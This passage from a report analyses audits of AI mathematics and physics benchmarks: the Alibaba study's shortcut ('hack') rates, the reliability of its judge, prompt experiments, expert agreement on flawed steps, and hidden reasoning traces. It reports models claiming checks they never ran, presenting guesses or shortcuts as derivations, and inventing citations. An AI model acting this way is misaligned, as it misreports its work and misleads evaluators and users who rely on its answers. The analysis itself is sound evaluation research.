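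The solution therefore passes the test of derivational support, provided that the six numbers are prime and the multiplication is correct, both of which anyone can check from the answer. The study's guidelines allow a solver to test candidates when experts accept that method and the check is conclusive. Experts might still reject the method here, but Ren and colleagues do not describe the number-theoretic derivation they have in mind, and standard algorithms for factoring large numbers are also organised searches. At most, the example is a rigorous shortcut. The study treats unintended methods as invalid, whereas Epoch AI kept the two categories separate when it called the numerical shortcuts on Pantone's problems valid.

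A search still needs checking, because models' solutions sometimes include claims of calculations that the models did not do. Another mathematics solution listed a number as prime after a supposedly exhaustive check, but the number equals 23² × 1,867. The early judge had accepted the claim, and the expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

The objection applies only to the solutions flagged for numerical search or enumeration, which are 66 of the 405 flagged mathematics solutions, or about 16%. Even if every one of these searches had been conclusive, about five-sixths of the flags would remain. In most of those, the solver gave a formula or answer without deriving it, which unique factorisation does not justify.

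### How the experts labelled 300 solutions

The experts read a sample that deliberately included many solutions an AI judge had flagged for shortcuts, rather than a random sample. Ren and colleagues wrote the audit prompt with help from Claude Opus 4.7, and a computer scientist refined it on examples read by hand. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used this prompt to audit solutions by GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude audited Gemini's. Because shortcuts were rare in some subjects, the researchers aimed for 17 flagged and 17 passed solutions for each combination of model and subject. They ended up with 107 flagged and 193 passed solutions, which they shuffled and blinded.

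Of the 300 solutions, 101 were in mathematics. Eight experts with PhDs in mathematics labeled about 13 each. Each solution had one reader, who followed written guidelines and later reviewed and corrected their own labels. Self-review can catch slips, but it does not show how often a second expert would have agreed.

The experts found shortcuts in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 26.5% of the physics solutions and 33.0% of the chemistry solutions. These percentages are consistent with 45 of 98, 26 of 98 and 32 of 97 solutions. The total, 103 of 293, matches the counts Ren and colleagues use to test their judge, so seven of the 300 solutions seem to be missing from these counts.

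The 45.9% does not estimate how often models take shortcuts on research-level mathematics. The published error rates imply that the first judge had flagged 51 of the 101 mathematics solutions in the sample. It had flagged only about 31% of all the mathematics solutions by the same three models. The sample also combined solutions to Humanity's Last Exam with solutions to IMO-Bench, a collection of Olympiad-style problems. It apparently included wrong answers too, since some of the solutions that the first judge flagged by mistake contained what the study calls honest errors.

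One can partly correct for the enrichment. The experts confirmed 76.5% of the flags in mathematics and found hacks in 14.0% of the solutions the first judge had passed. If these rates hold for the full set, the share of hacks is 0.765 × 31% + 0.140 × 69%, or about 33%. Ren and colleagues made this correction for each model separately and got about 37%. Both estimates are well below 45.9%, but they would still mean that the three models took shortcuts in at least a third of their mathematics solutions, counting both correct and incorrect ones.

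The experts also noticed that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or conditions that nothing could satisfy. Yeadon and colleagues found a much higher rate, 16 in 99, in physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The two figures are compatible because Yeadon and colleagues looked closely for such faults, whereas the Alibaba study's experts came across them while labelling solutions.

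### The two rates the judge produced

Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labelled solutions to tune the final judge and held back 120 to test it. The judge is a panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which are given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The panel flags a solution if at least two models vote to flag it. It agreed with the experts on 75.0% of the test set, about the same as on the solutions used for tuning.

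A separate check compares each final answer with the reference. The study then calculates two rates. The first, the hack ratio, is the share of all solutions that the judge flags, including those with wrong answers, although the study's own definition of a hack requires a correct answer. The hack ratio was 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.3% on its mathematics problems. The second rate is the share of correct answers that the judge flags. Across the contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam combined, in all three subjects, it ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% depending on the model.

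GPT-5.5's results show how the two rates differ. Out of every 100 solutions, 48.1 had the correct answer and 38.0 had the correct answer and no flag, so the judge flagged (48.1 − 38.0) / 48.1 = 21% of the correct answers. Out of every 100 solutions, the judge flagged 22.0, of which 10.1 had correct answers and 11.9 had wrong ones. Only the 10.1 with correct answers can have inflated the score. The next table gives both rates for eight of the eleven models.

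| Model | Correct answers | Flagged, among all solutions | Flagged, among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

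The choice of rate can change the conclusion. Ren and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 had nearly double the hack ratio of Opus 4.7. The whole increase comes from wrong answers. Per 100 solutions, the judge flagged 30.2 wrong ones by Opus 4.8 and 12.0 by Opus 4.7, but only 8.0 correct ones by Opus 4.8 and 8.9 by Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 may well have guessed more often when it was stuck, but shortcuts contributed no more to its score than to that of Opus 4.7.

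The study concludes that reported scores overstate the ability of weaker models more. This is true of the two weakest models in the table, but GPT-5.2 had a slightly smaller share of its correct answers flagged than GPT-5.5, despite having fewer than half as many. GPT-4.1's flagged share of 44.1% also rests on very few answers. The published percentages are consistent with 15 flagged solutions among 34 correct ones, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 27% to 62%.

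The voting rule makes comparisons between models harder still. Ren and colleagues did not let a model vote on its own solutions, as GPT-5.2 had flagged 35.3% of its own solutions in an earlier test but 41.9% of other models'. Solutions by the three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini, were therefore flagged only if both other judges voted to flag them, while solutions by the other eight models needed two votes out of three. A third vote can only add flags, because it matters only when the first two judges disagree. The rule therefore lowers the three judges' rates relative to those of the other models, and Gemini has the lowest rate among correct answers.

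The check of final answers was also lenient, accepting any number within 5% of the reference. That suits a measured quantity in physics but not a count in mathematics. In the cake problem, where the answer is 1,276, someone who mistook the 1,225 crossings for the number of pieces would pass with an error of 4%. A rough guess can therefore be counted as a correct answer reached by a shortcut. Ren and colleagues do not report how many mathematics answers passed only because of this tolerance.

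Their finding that shortcuts become more common on harder problems is more robust. In mathematics, the judge flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 38.3% of those to contest problems and 41.3% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. Part of the rise comes from weaker models, which attempted only the harder sets. The rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%, when counting only the strongest current version from each developer's line and combining all three subjects.

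### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues call every rate they report a conservative lower bound because the judge missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported. It missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions.

The balance between these errors depends on how common shortcuts are. If a model never took one, the judge would have nothing to miss, and every flag would be false. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation. For a judge of this kind, the expected share of flagged solutions is

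true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-flag rate.

The hit rate here is 63/103, or 61.2%, and the false-flag rate is 32/190, or 16.8%. The following calculation, which is not in the Alibaba study, assumes that both rates are the same for every model and problem set.

| True share of shortcuts | Share the judge would flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 21.3% |
| 20% | 25.7% |
| 30% | 30.1% |
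| 40% | 34.6% |
| 50% | 39.0% |

The two columns are equal at 16.8 / (16.8 + 38.8), or about 30%. The judge would overcount shortcuts below that point and undercount them above it. Most of the rates among correct answers are well below 30%, so on this assumption they would be overestimates. To recover the true share, Lee and colleagues subtract the false-flag rate from the reported rate and divide by the difference between the hit rate and the false-flag rate. For GPT-5.5, this turns 21.0% into (21.0 − 16.8) / (61.2 − 16.8), or about 9%.

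The same correction for Gemini's 8.2% gives a negative share, which is impossible, so the judge's error rates must differ from case to case. The easy problems confirm this. The judge flagged 2.2% of the 603 solutions to easy problems, about 13. If it had wrongly flagged 16.8% of clean solutions there too, it would have flagged about 100 even if none contained a shortcut. The corrected 9% for GPT-5.5 is therefore no more reliable than the reported 21%. It shows only that, given the errors found on the labelled sample, the true share could be below 21%.

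Some considerations favour Ren and colleagues. The labelled sample over-represents solutions that Gemini had flagged, and Gemini also votes on the final panel, so the hit rate and the false-flag rate are probably both lower in the full set than in the sample. False flags may also be rarer among correct answers, because some of the known ones were honest mistakes that the early judge took for fabrications. The hack ratio for Humanity's Last Exam as a whole is quite plausibly an undercount, and the simple correction would raise it from 37.4% to about 46%.

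The case for treating the judge's figures as a lower bound is weaker in mathematics. The published rates imply that the judge caught 34 of 45 shortcuts and wrongly flagged 9 of 53 clean solutions, so its total was only two too low. With these error rates, missed shortcuts and false flags cancel out when the true rate is about 41%, which is almost exactly the hack ratio the judge reported for mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. That figure could be about right, and the lower rates reported for many individual models could be too high.

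All the labelled solutions came from three of the eleven models, and a judge's error rates may not carry over to the rest. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested one automatic judge on two models' answers to biology questions. He measured the difference between the judge's hit rate and its false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The difference was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When he corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, the comparison could confidently favour the wrong model. For the Alibaba panel, the difference is 0.44 overall, but nobody has measured it separately for GPT-5.5 or Kimi K3.

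### What happened when the prompt forbade shortcuts

Ren and colleagues reasoned that if models could solve these problems properly, they would do so when told not to take shortcuts. They wrote four prompts based on the experts' labels and tested them on the three panel models. One listed the forbidden strategies, another required proof that the answer was the only possible one, and a third stated the grading rule but allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method. The fourth and strictest required the model to name its method before starting and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four told the model that, if it had no complete derivation, it should write that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

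On a difficult subset of the mathematics problems, the strictest prompt reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, and abstentions rose from 0% to 27.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost accuracy had depended on shortcuts.

Accuracy fell by 13.3 points, of which 7.3 came from correct answers the judge would have flagged and 6.0 from correct answers it rated clean. This supports "much" but little more, since nearly half of the loss came from clean solutions. Abstentions rose by twice as much as accuracy fell, so the prompt also removed many wrong answers.

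The results for all the hard mathematics problems, from contests and Humanity's Last Exam together, show how much depends on the prompt.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and unflagged | Correct but flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.8% | 41.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| List of forbidden strategies | 48.5% | 42.9% | 5.6% | 15.2% |
| Proof that the answer is the only one | 48.1% | 42.7% | 5.4% | 18.1% |
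| Grading rule, search allowed if intended | 51.5% | 44.6% | 6.9% | 15.0% |
| Method named in advance | 44.0% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 27.7% |

Accuracy barely changed with the third new prompt, which allowed search where appropriate, but the flagged share fell by 4.1 points and the unflagged share rose by 2.8. On these figures, a model that had taken a shortcut could often have produced an acceptable solution. Ren and colleagues found the same on contest problems and accept that the prompts turned some shortcuts there into honest derivations. They argue that this did not happen on the hardest problems, where the unflagged share stayed roughly flat across the prompts.

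A flat line has more than one explanation, however, because a model may abstain when it could have derived the answer as well as when it could not. The strictest prompt told models to withhold even a correct answer if one key step was a guess. Under that prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.2 points of correct, unflagged answers across all three subjects, while Gemini lost 0.6. The two had scored almost the same on these problems at the start, so the difference probably reflects how readily each model abstained as well as what it could solve. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that an overly strict prompt can suppress honest work.

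The new prompts may also have made it easier for flawed solutions to pass the judge. They described the same faults the judge checks for, and an earlier version of the judge had tended to accept text that merely looked like a derivation. A model might still have found an answer by trial and then written an argument around it, in which case the fall in flagged solutions would partly reflect better presentation. Experts did not label the solutions produced under the new prompts, so this possibility remains open.

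### Replies and replication

As of November 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the labelling or the prompt experiment. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) discusses the study alongside his own work on invented references and notes that it is an unreviewed preprint. He considers its validation by blinded experts stronger than his own, which relied on a single annotator. The Alibaba study had more annotators, but only one read each solution. Naboulsi also repeats the claim that the study's rates are lower bounds because the judge missed 39% of confirmed hacks, but he does not account for the judge's false flags.

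He does find a similar trend in his own data, with models inventing more references when real ones are harder to supply. In another partial parallel, Mang and colleagues gave leading 2025 models 32 contest problems, chosen because every correct answer they had examined from their small model had unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because of this selection, the shares are weak evidence about ordinary benchmarks, but they show that strong models outside the Alibaba study also reached correct answers by unsound reasoning. Ren and colleagues have released their guidelines and audit prompts, so another group could ask a second expert to label the same kind of solutions.

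## September 2026: how far expert readers agree about a flawed argument

In the Alibaba study, one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed. The best available measurement comes from Yeadon and colleagues, who had several readers label the same solutions independently. Their study used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, not research mathematics, and the readers looked for false steps rather than shortcuts.

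### How the solutions got their labels

Humanity's Last Exam has 228 questions in physics and its subfields. Yeadon and colleagues kept the 144 that had no images and required an exact answer, then removed those that tested recall rather than multi-step reasoning. That left 99. They set aside nine for a pilot and dropped 11 during labelling because they were inconsistent or had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions to the remaining 79, for a total of 237.

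The models had to number their steps and put one logical operation in each. Every solution then received two labels: whether the final answer was correct, and which step, if any, was the first to state something false. The second label went to the first false step even if that step didn't affect the answer. For example, if a body starts at height *R*, step 2 gives the height as 2*R*, and an unrelated mistake in step 7 determines the answer, the label is step 2. Choosing the mistake that mattered most would have required a further judgement, which the researchers expected to be less reliable. Abandoning an approach did not count as an error, but a false statement made while trying it did.

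Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it and Claude replied. Claude gave a final verdict after seeing a label that GPT-5.5 had produced on its own. The study's lead author settled the disagreements without knowing which side had proposed which label, and consulted newer models while doing so. For the 63 solutions that no physicist had labelled, the lead author was the only human judge.

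Even among the physicists, two people rarely read the same solution. The group returned 204 complete sets of labels for 198 solutions, some of which the study later excluded, so at most six solutions had a second reader. The figures for agreement between people therefore come from the pilot.

### What six readers agreed on

For the pilot, the lead author labelled the solutions to three of the nine questions to serve as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently labelled the 18 solutions to the other six questions. The table shows the share of annotator pairs that agreed, next to the agreement between physicists and debating models in the main study.

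| Judgement | Pairs of readers in the pilot | Physicists and debating models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 0.930 | 0.956 |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 0.859 | 0.793 |
| Which step is the first false one? | 0.434 | 0.514 |
| The same, allowing a difference of one step | 0.643 | Not reported |

All six readers agreed about the final answer for 15 of the 18 solutions. Even this judgement can be disputed. For example, the rules did not automatically accept 0.18 as a match for 0.175, because rounding can make two numbers match when the calculation does not support it.

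The 0.859 for the presence of an error is less reassuring than it looks, because a wrong answer shows that the solution contains an error, and auditors of correct answers don't have that clue. In the main study, all 83 solutions with wrong answers contained an error, as did 24 of the 154 with correct answers. Someone who never read the arguments and reported an error exactly when the answer was wrong would match the final labels on 213 of the 237 solutions, or 90%.

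Yeadon and colleagues do not give a separate agreement figure for correct answers, but it was probably lower than the overall figure. In the main study, the physicists and the debating models disagreed about whether there was an error in about 36 of the 174 solutions. The published figures don't exclude the extreme case in which all 36 had correct answers, which would mean disagreement on roughly a third of the correct answers.

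Readers had much more trouble locating the error. Two readers named the same step less than half the time, often because adjacent steps were both defensible choices. Agreement was still far above chance, at 51.4% in the main study compared with 15.1% for random placement. A single expert's report that an argument fails at step 6 is therefore useful evidence of an error near step 6, but another expert may well point to a different step.

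The pilot covered only six questions, too few to justify the three decimal places it reports. Its readers had also studied the same worked examples, which may have made them agree more than experts given only written guidelines would.

### Two ratings that had to go

In the pilot, annotators also rated how coherent each solution was and chose a category for its error. One coherence rating accounted for 92.2% of 103 judgements. Two people who each picked that rating 92.2% of the time without looking at the solution would agree at least 85% of the time (0.922 × 0.922), so even high agreement would have meant little. Two error categories accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgements. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both questions from the main study.

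This is a bad sign for finer labels such as "heuristic" or "guessed", though not a direct test of them. It may be that most of the solutions were coherent and that physics errors mostly come in two kinds. But applying the finer labels takes more judgement than finding a false statement. To call an answer heuristic, a reader must decide which step the answer depends on and whether the text justifies that step, which is close to the judgement of causal importance that the physics study avoided. To call an answer guessed or recalled, the reader must also infer where a claim came from.

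All three referees of one solution to Problem 1 in First Proof's second batch objected that it failed to cite similar arguments in the literature, including work by a mathematician named Turetsky. According to the review that Abouzaid and colleagues quote, it seemed "reasonably likely" that the system had used Turetsky's work, partly because the problem and the title of Turetsky's paper had keywords in common. The referees could not establish, however, that the model had recalled the argument.

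In the Alibaba study, too, experts and an AI judge agreed on the type of shortcut for fewer than half of the solutions both had flagged. Nobody appears to have measured how often two mathematicians choose the same type. Until someone does, a count of shortcut solutions deserves more confidence than a breakdown of how many were guessed, recalled or extrapolated.

### Agreement among mathematicians

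Several studies have measured agreement on mathematical proofs, mostly below research level. *GTBench* (2026) asked three experts to grade models' proofs in graduate-level graph theory and reported Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa across pairs of experts was 0.68 for proofs written under an ordinary prompt and 0.61 for proofs written under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Results varied widely between pairs. One pair's kappa fell from 0.77 with the ordinary prompt to 0.48 with the step-by-step prompt, while another's rose from 0.69 to 0.83.

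The physics pilot's 85.9% agreement can be roughly converted to kappa by assuming that errors were as common there as in the main study, where 45% of solutions had one. Two readers would then agree by chance about 50.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.72. On these figures, graph theorists agree about proofs no more closely than physicists agree about whether a solution contains an error, though the two groups were making different judgements.

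Contest proofs yield similar results. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts score 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. Among the 41% of proofs scored by more than one expert, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts had trained together and used a marking scheme written for each problem. Many proofs were also poor (average scores ranged from 1.26 to 3.09 depending on the contest), and experts can easily agree that a hopeless proof deserves 0 or 1. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports an accuracy of 90.4%, give or take 2.6 points, for human proof graders and 89.3% for GPT-5.

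Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBench*, had 48 experts grade more than 1,300 proofs at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. They assigned two experts to each problem whenever possible and a third to settle disputes. A proof passed with a score of at least 0.9 out of 1, which allowed lapses in exposition. The next score down, 0.75, typically went to a plausible proof with a subtle but fatal gap. The experts spent over 1,000 hours grading, or about three-quarters of an hour per proof, far less than the day and a half that First Proof's referees needed for research-level proofs.

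Nobody appears to have calculated an agreement rate for research-level proofs, but Abouzaid and colleagues published the individual referees' recommendations. On Problem 1, all the referees of the second and third systems' solutions asked for minor revisions, and both referees of the fourth system's solution rejected it. They disagreed only on the first system's solution, which one referee considered essentially flawless while the other asked for minor revisions. On Problem 3, all three referees passed one of the first two solutions and rejected the other. These six cases are too few to represent all 39 proofs. The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, though they were told to reach their own verdicts.

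The split on Problem 1 also shows how much a verdict depends on what the reader is asked to judge. The referee who called the solution essentially flawless had noticed a misleading or even false description of the proof strategy, but found that it played no part in the proof. The physics study counted false side remarks as errors. If the description was false, readers who agreed about the mathematics could call the solution essentially flawless under one set of rules and find an error in it under the other.

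Referees have reason to disagree more about machine-written proofs than about their colleagues' proofs. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that First Proof's organisers found some first-round solutions nearly impossible to check. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI proofs may contain a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation or overstate a result they cite. A reader who skims the calculation can then reach the opposite verdict from one who works through it.

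For its third batch, released in October 2026, First Proof again used two or three referees per submission. It scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for declining to answer, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. A submission counted as correct from 0.5 upwards, a threshold that *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes allows minor errors that are easy to fix. By this standard, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil, an academic system, solved nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

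### The correct answers that hid a false step

In the physics study, 24 of the 154 solutions with correct answers (about 16%) contained a false step. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 22%, but it should be somewhat wider because each question contributed up to three correct solutions.

Readers also disagreed more often about these 24 solutions than about the rest. The lead author had to set a label for 16 of them (67%), compared with 26 of the other 213 solutions (12%). Readers could disagree about where an error was as well as whether there was one. If all 16 disputes were about where the error was, the 16% figure would not change. If the lead author was wrong each time and none of the 16 contained an error, only eight flawed solutions would remain, or about 5% of the correct answers.

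Most of the false steps had no effect on the answer. Yeadon and colleagues sorted them by their role:

- Eight occurred in an exploratory passage, or the model repaired them before reaching its conclusion.
- Seven concerned side remarks that the question did not ask about.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that left the answer unchanged. In one, the model inserted the same wrong factor, equal to 1 or −1, into two expressions and then multiplied them, so the factor disappeared.
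- Two left the answer without a valid argument.

One of the last two solutions concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. Part of the problem was to determine whether a particular resonance frequency moves up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass. In the other solution, the model had to count how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. It claimed that two of them are equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

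These two are about 1% of the correct answers. Neither that figure nor the 16% is comparable with the shares of shortcut solutions in other audits. The physics study did not count an unproved but plausible claim as an error, so any of the 130 solutions it labelled clean could rest on a pattern that the model never proved. Conversely, an auditor looking for shortcuts would have no reason to flag a slip that the model corrected two steps later. The 16% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of shortcuts.

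The selection of questions matters too. By leaving out multiple-choice and recall questions, Yeadon and colleagues probably reduced the number of lucky answers.

### When the reader knows the answer

Auditors of correct answers normally know that the answers are correct. To test whether knowing this affects reviewers, Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check the 237 solutions for errors, first without the reference answer and then with it. In the second prompt, they told the models that the reference was known to be correct and warned them that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

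When given the answer, the models detected errors in solutions with wrong answers 30 percentage points more often on average. On the 24 solutions with correct answers and a false step, detection fell by 8 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the models may not have become worse at finding these errors, but there is no evidence that they improved. A reviewer can spot a wrong answer by comparing it with the given one, without reading the argument, but that comparison can't reveal a false step in a solution whose answer is correct.

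A second experiment used the same solutions and varied only the answer presented as correct. When seven of the models were given a flawed solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a model had earlier located the exact first error without help. The models passed the solution in two of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

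The effect also worked in reverse. When the models received a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, the share of these solutions they flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags named a step within the argument instead of the conclusion. The false answer apparently led the models to report errors in valid steps. Stronger models were also affected. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it received no answer, but only 19% when it received a false answer that matched the solution's conclusion.

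No comparable experiment on mathematicians or physicists appears to exist. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that they labeled solutions with the reference answer in view, which could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers. If they missed any, the true count is higher than 24. Some deference to a correct answer is reasonable, since sound arguments produce correct answers more reliably than unsound ones. But a reader who is looking for a particular step can still notice a flaw. The mathematician who noticed o3-mini-high's unproved conjecture did so even though the answer was right.

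Knowing the whole intended proof may help a grader more than knowing only the final answer. Ma and colleagues tested this on model graders. Without any reference material, OpenAI's o3 scored proofs 0.92 points higher than the experts did, on a scale from 0 to 7. With a reference solution the gap fell to 0.48, and with a marking scheme as well it almost disappeared. The experts had used the same marking schemes, so part of the improvement may have come only from the model following the same instructions. Still, a problem's author, who knows the intended proof, may be less likely to overrate a flawed one than an outside reader who knows only the final answer.

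### When the reference answer is wrong

False reference answers also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions, or 16% (95% interval roughly 10% to 25%). They reported the errors to the benchmark's organisers. The corrections affected 14 of the 79 questions in the main study, or 18%.

Other questions had no single right answer. One about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The stored answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that chose it would lose the point even if its reasoning was sound. Three more described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine an answer.

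*HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and revised edition of the benchmark, cites a July 2025 claim by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The revised edition still contains disputed questions. That estimate does not carry over to the mathematics questions, but FrontierMath's many corrections show that mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors.

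When a solution earns credit by matching a faulty reference answer, an auditor who reads it has good reason to trust the conclusion and less reason to suspect the argument, just as the models did when they received a matching false answer. Yeadon and colleagues point out this parallel. They limited the risk in their own study by checking the reference answers and using the corrected ones to label the solutions and brief the reviewing models.

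## What hidden and summarized reasoning keeps from reviewers

The physicists who worked with Yeadon and colleagues read numbered steps that the models wrote on request, but they did not see any earlier working text. Most people who audit the strongest models have the same problem, because the developers do not release raw traces.

### What developers have shown since o1

OpenAI released o1, the first of the current reasoning models, in September 2024. The company has not published raw reasoning traces since that year, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Outsiders usually get a summary instead. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) excludes GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from its comparison because their programming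 interfaces return only "abstractive summaries", or paraphrases, of the traces.

A summary of a model's reasoning can lose signs of doubt. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) estimates how far to trust an answer from the balance of hedging and checking in a model's text. On raw traces, this method ranked first more often than any other tested, but it did not on summaries from Claude, Grok and Gemini models. The raw traces came from other models, so the comparison is loose. Still, a summary could easily omit a hesitation just before an unproved step, which would interest an auditor.

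In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought, another name for the trace, and that anyone could "just go and look at it". According to the magazine, OpenAI had instead released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. The summary may help a mathematician follow the proof, but it is poor evidence of whether the decisive idea came from a small case, a failed attempt or a remembered paper, because the experts and Codex decided what to keep.

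OpenAI has occasionally given outsiders private access, as when it sent o3-mini-high's traces to Ho and colleagues. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent case. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. That investigation concerned a hacking incident, not mathematics.

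Open-weight models are the main exception. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models and save everything they generate. Roytburg and colleagues analysed 84,396 traces from 12 such models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. An auditor could read these traces in full. But the FrontierMath solutions that mathematicians have publicly commented on came from closed models made by OpenAI and Google, so complete traces from the record-setting models have mostly been unavailable.

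### What each record can establish

A reviewer might also receive a log of the programs a model ran and the searches it made. The next table compares what a reviewer can learn about an answer from this log and from each of the other records, assuming each is complete and unedited.

| Record | Rigorous | Heuristic | Guessed | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | No evidence | No evidence | A long exact number makes a blind guess unlikely | No evidence |
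| Written solution | Establishes that a valid argument exists | Reveals an unproved step if the solution openly relies on it | Reveals a missing argument, but not whether the model had one | Reveals which results the solution cites, but not how the model found the answer |
| Reasoning summary | May mention an argument, usually in too little detail to check | May mention small cases, but an omission proves nothing | May mention a guess, but an omission proves nothing | May mention a source, but an omission proves nothing |
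| Tool and search log | Confirms calculations that a proof uses | Reveals which small cases the model computed | Reveals whether any calculation came before the answer | Reveals which papers a search returned, but nothing about memory |
| Raw trace | Reveals whether a written argument came before or after the answer | Reveals whether the model wrote out any attempt at a proof | Reveals an answer that appears without written support | Reveals recall if the model wrote down what it remembered |

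Reviewers can tell from a written solution whether the argument is rigorous, but not where the answer came from. A model that remembers the lazy caterer's formula could still write out the full, rigorous argument about segments.

A model can also derive a result soundly in its hidden reasoning and then only assert it in the answer, which may explain some of Grok 4's short answers. Careless explanations like this make a model's method look less rigorous than it was, while derivations added afterwards make it look more rigorous. No one can tell which effect is larger without the reasoning traces.

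### Gaps that surfaced in Deep Think's solutions

Epoch AI saw a little of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's hidden reasoning when it gave the model a second problem from the 2024 IMO. The problem concerns functions *f* on the rational numbers that satisfy at least one of two given equations for every pair of inputs. Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for a single such function, which is two.

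In nine of ten attempts, Deep Think answered one and claimed that the sum *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is always 0. The function *f*(*x*) = 2⌈*x*⌉ − *x*, where ⌈*x*⌉ is *x* rounded up to a whole number, is a counterexample. It satisfies the problem's condition, and the sum is 0 when *r* is a whole number but 2 when *r* = 1/2, because *f*(1/2) = 3/2 and *f*(−1/2) = 1/2. In the tenth attempt, the model found a function for which the sum takes two values but did not prove that no function could have more.

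Some of the responses contained the start of an argument, followed by a statement that it was incomplete. They also contained the phrases "the thought process" and "the thought block", which appeared to refer to the hidden text. Epoch AI interpreted this to mean that an argument had seemed solid in the hidden reasoning and that the model noticed the gap only when it wrote the argument out. It added that many human contestants had probably had the same experience.

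The evaluators could infer from these remarks, but not from the final answer, that the hidden reasoning probably contained an argument with a missing step. But the remarks are generated text too, so they may be unreliable. On the same problem, Deep Think often made up citations to support false statements. The remarks also didn't help anyone audit a correct answer, because the model didn't solve the problem. If a flawed argument happens to reach the right number, a reader who can't see the trace has to find the gap themselves unless the model mentions it.

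### Whether raw traces would be enough

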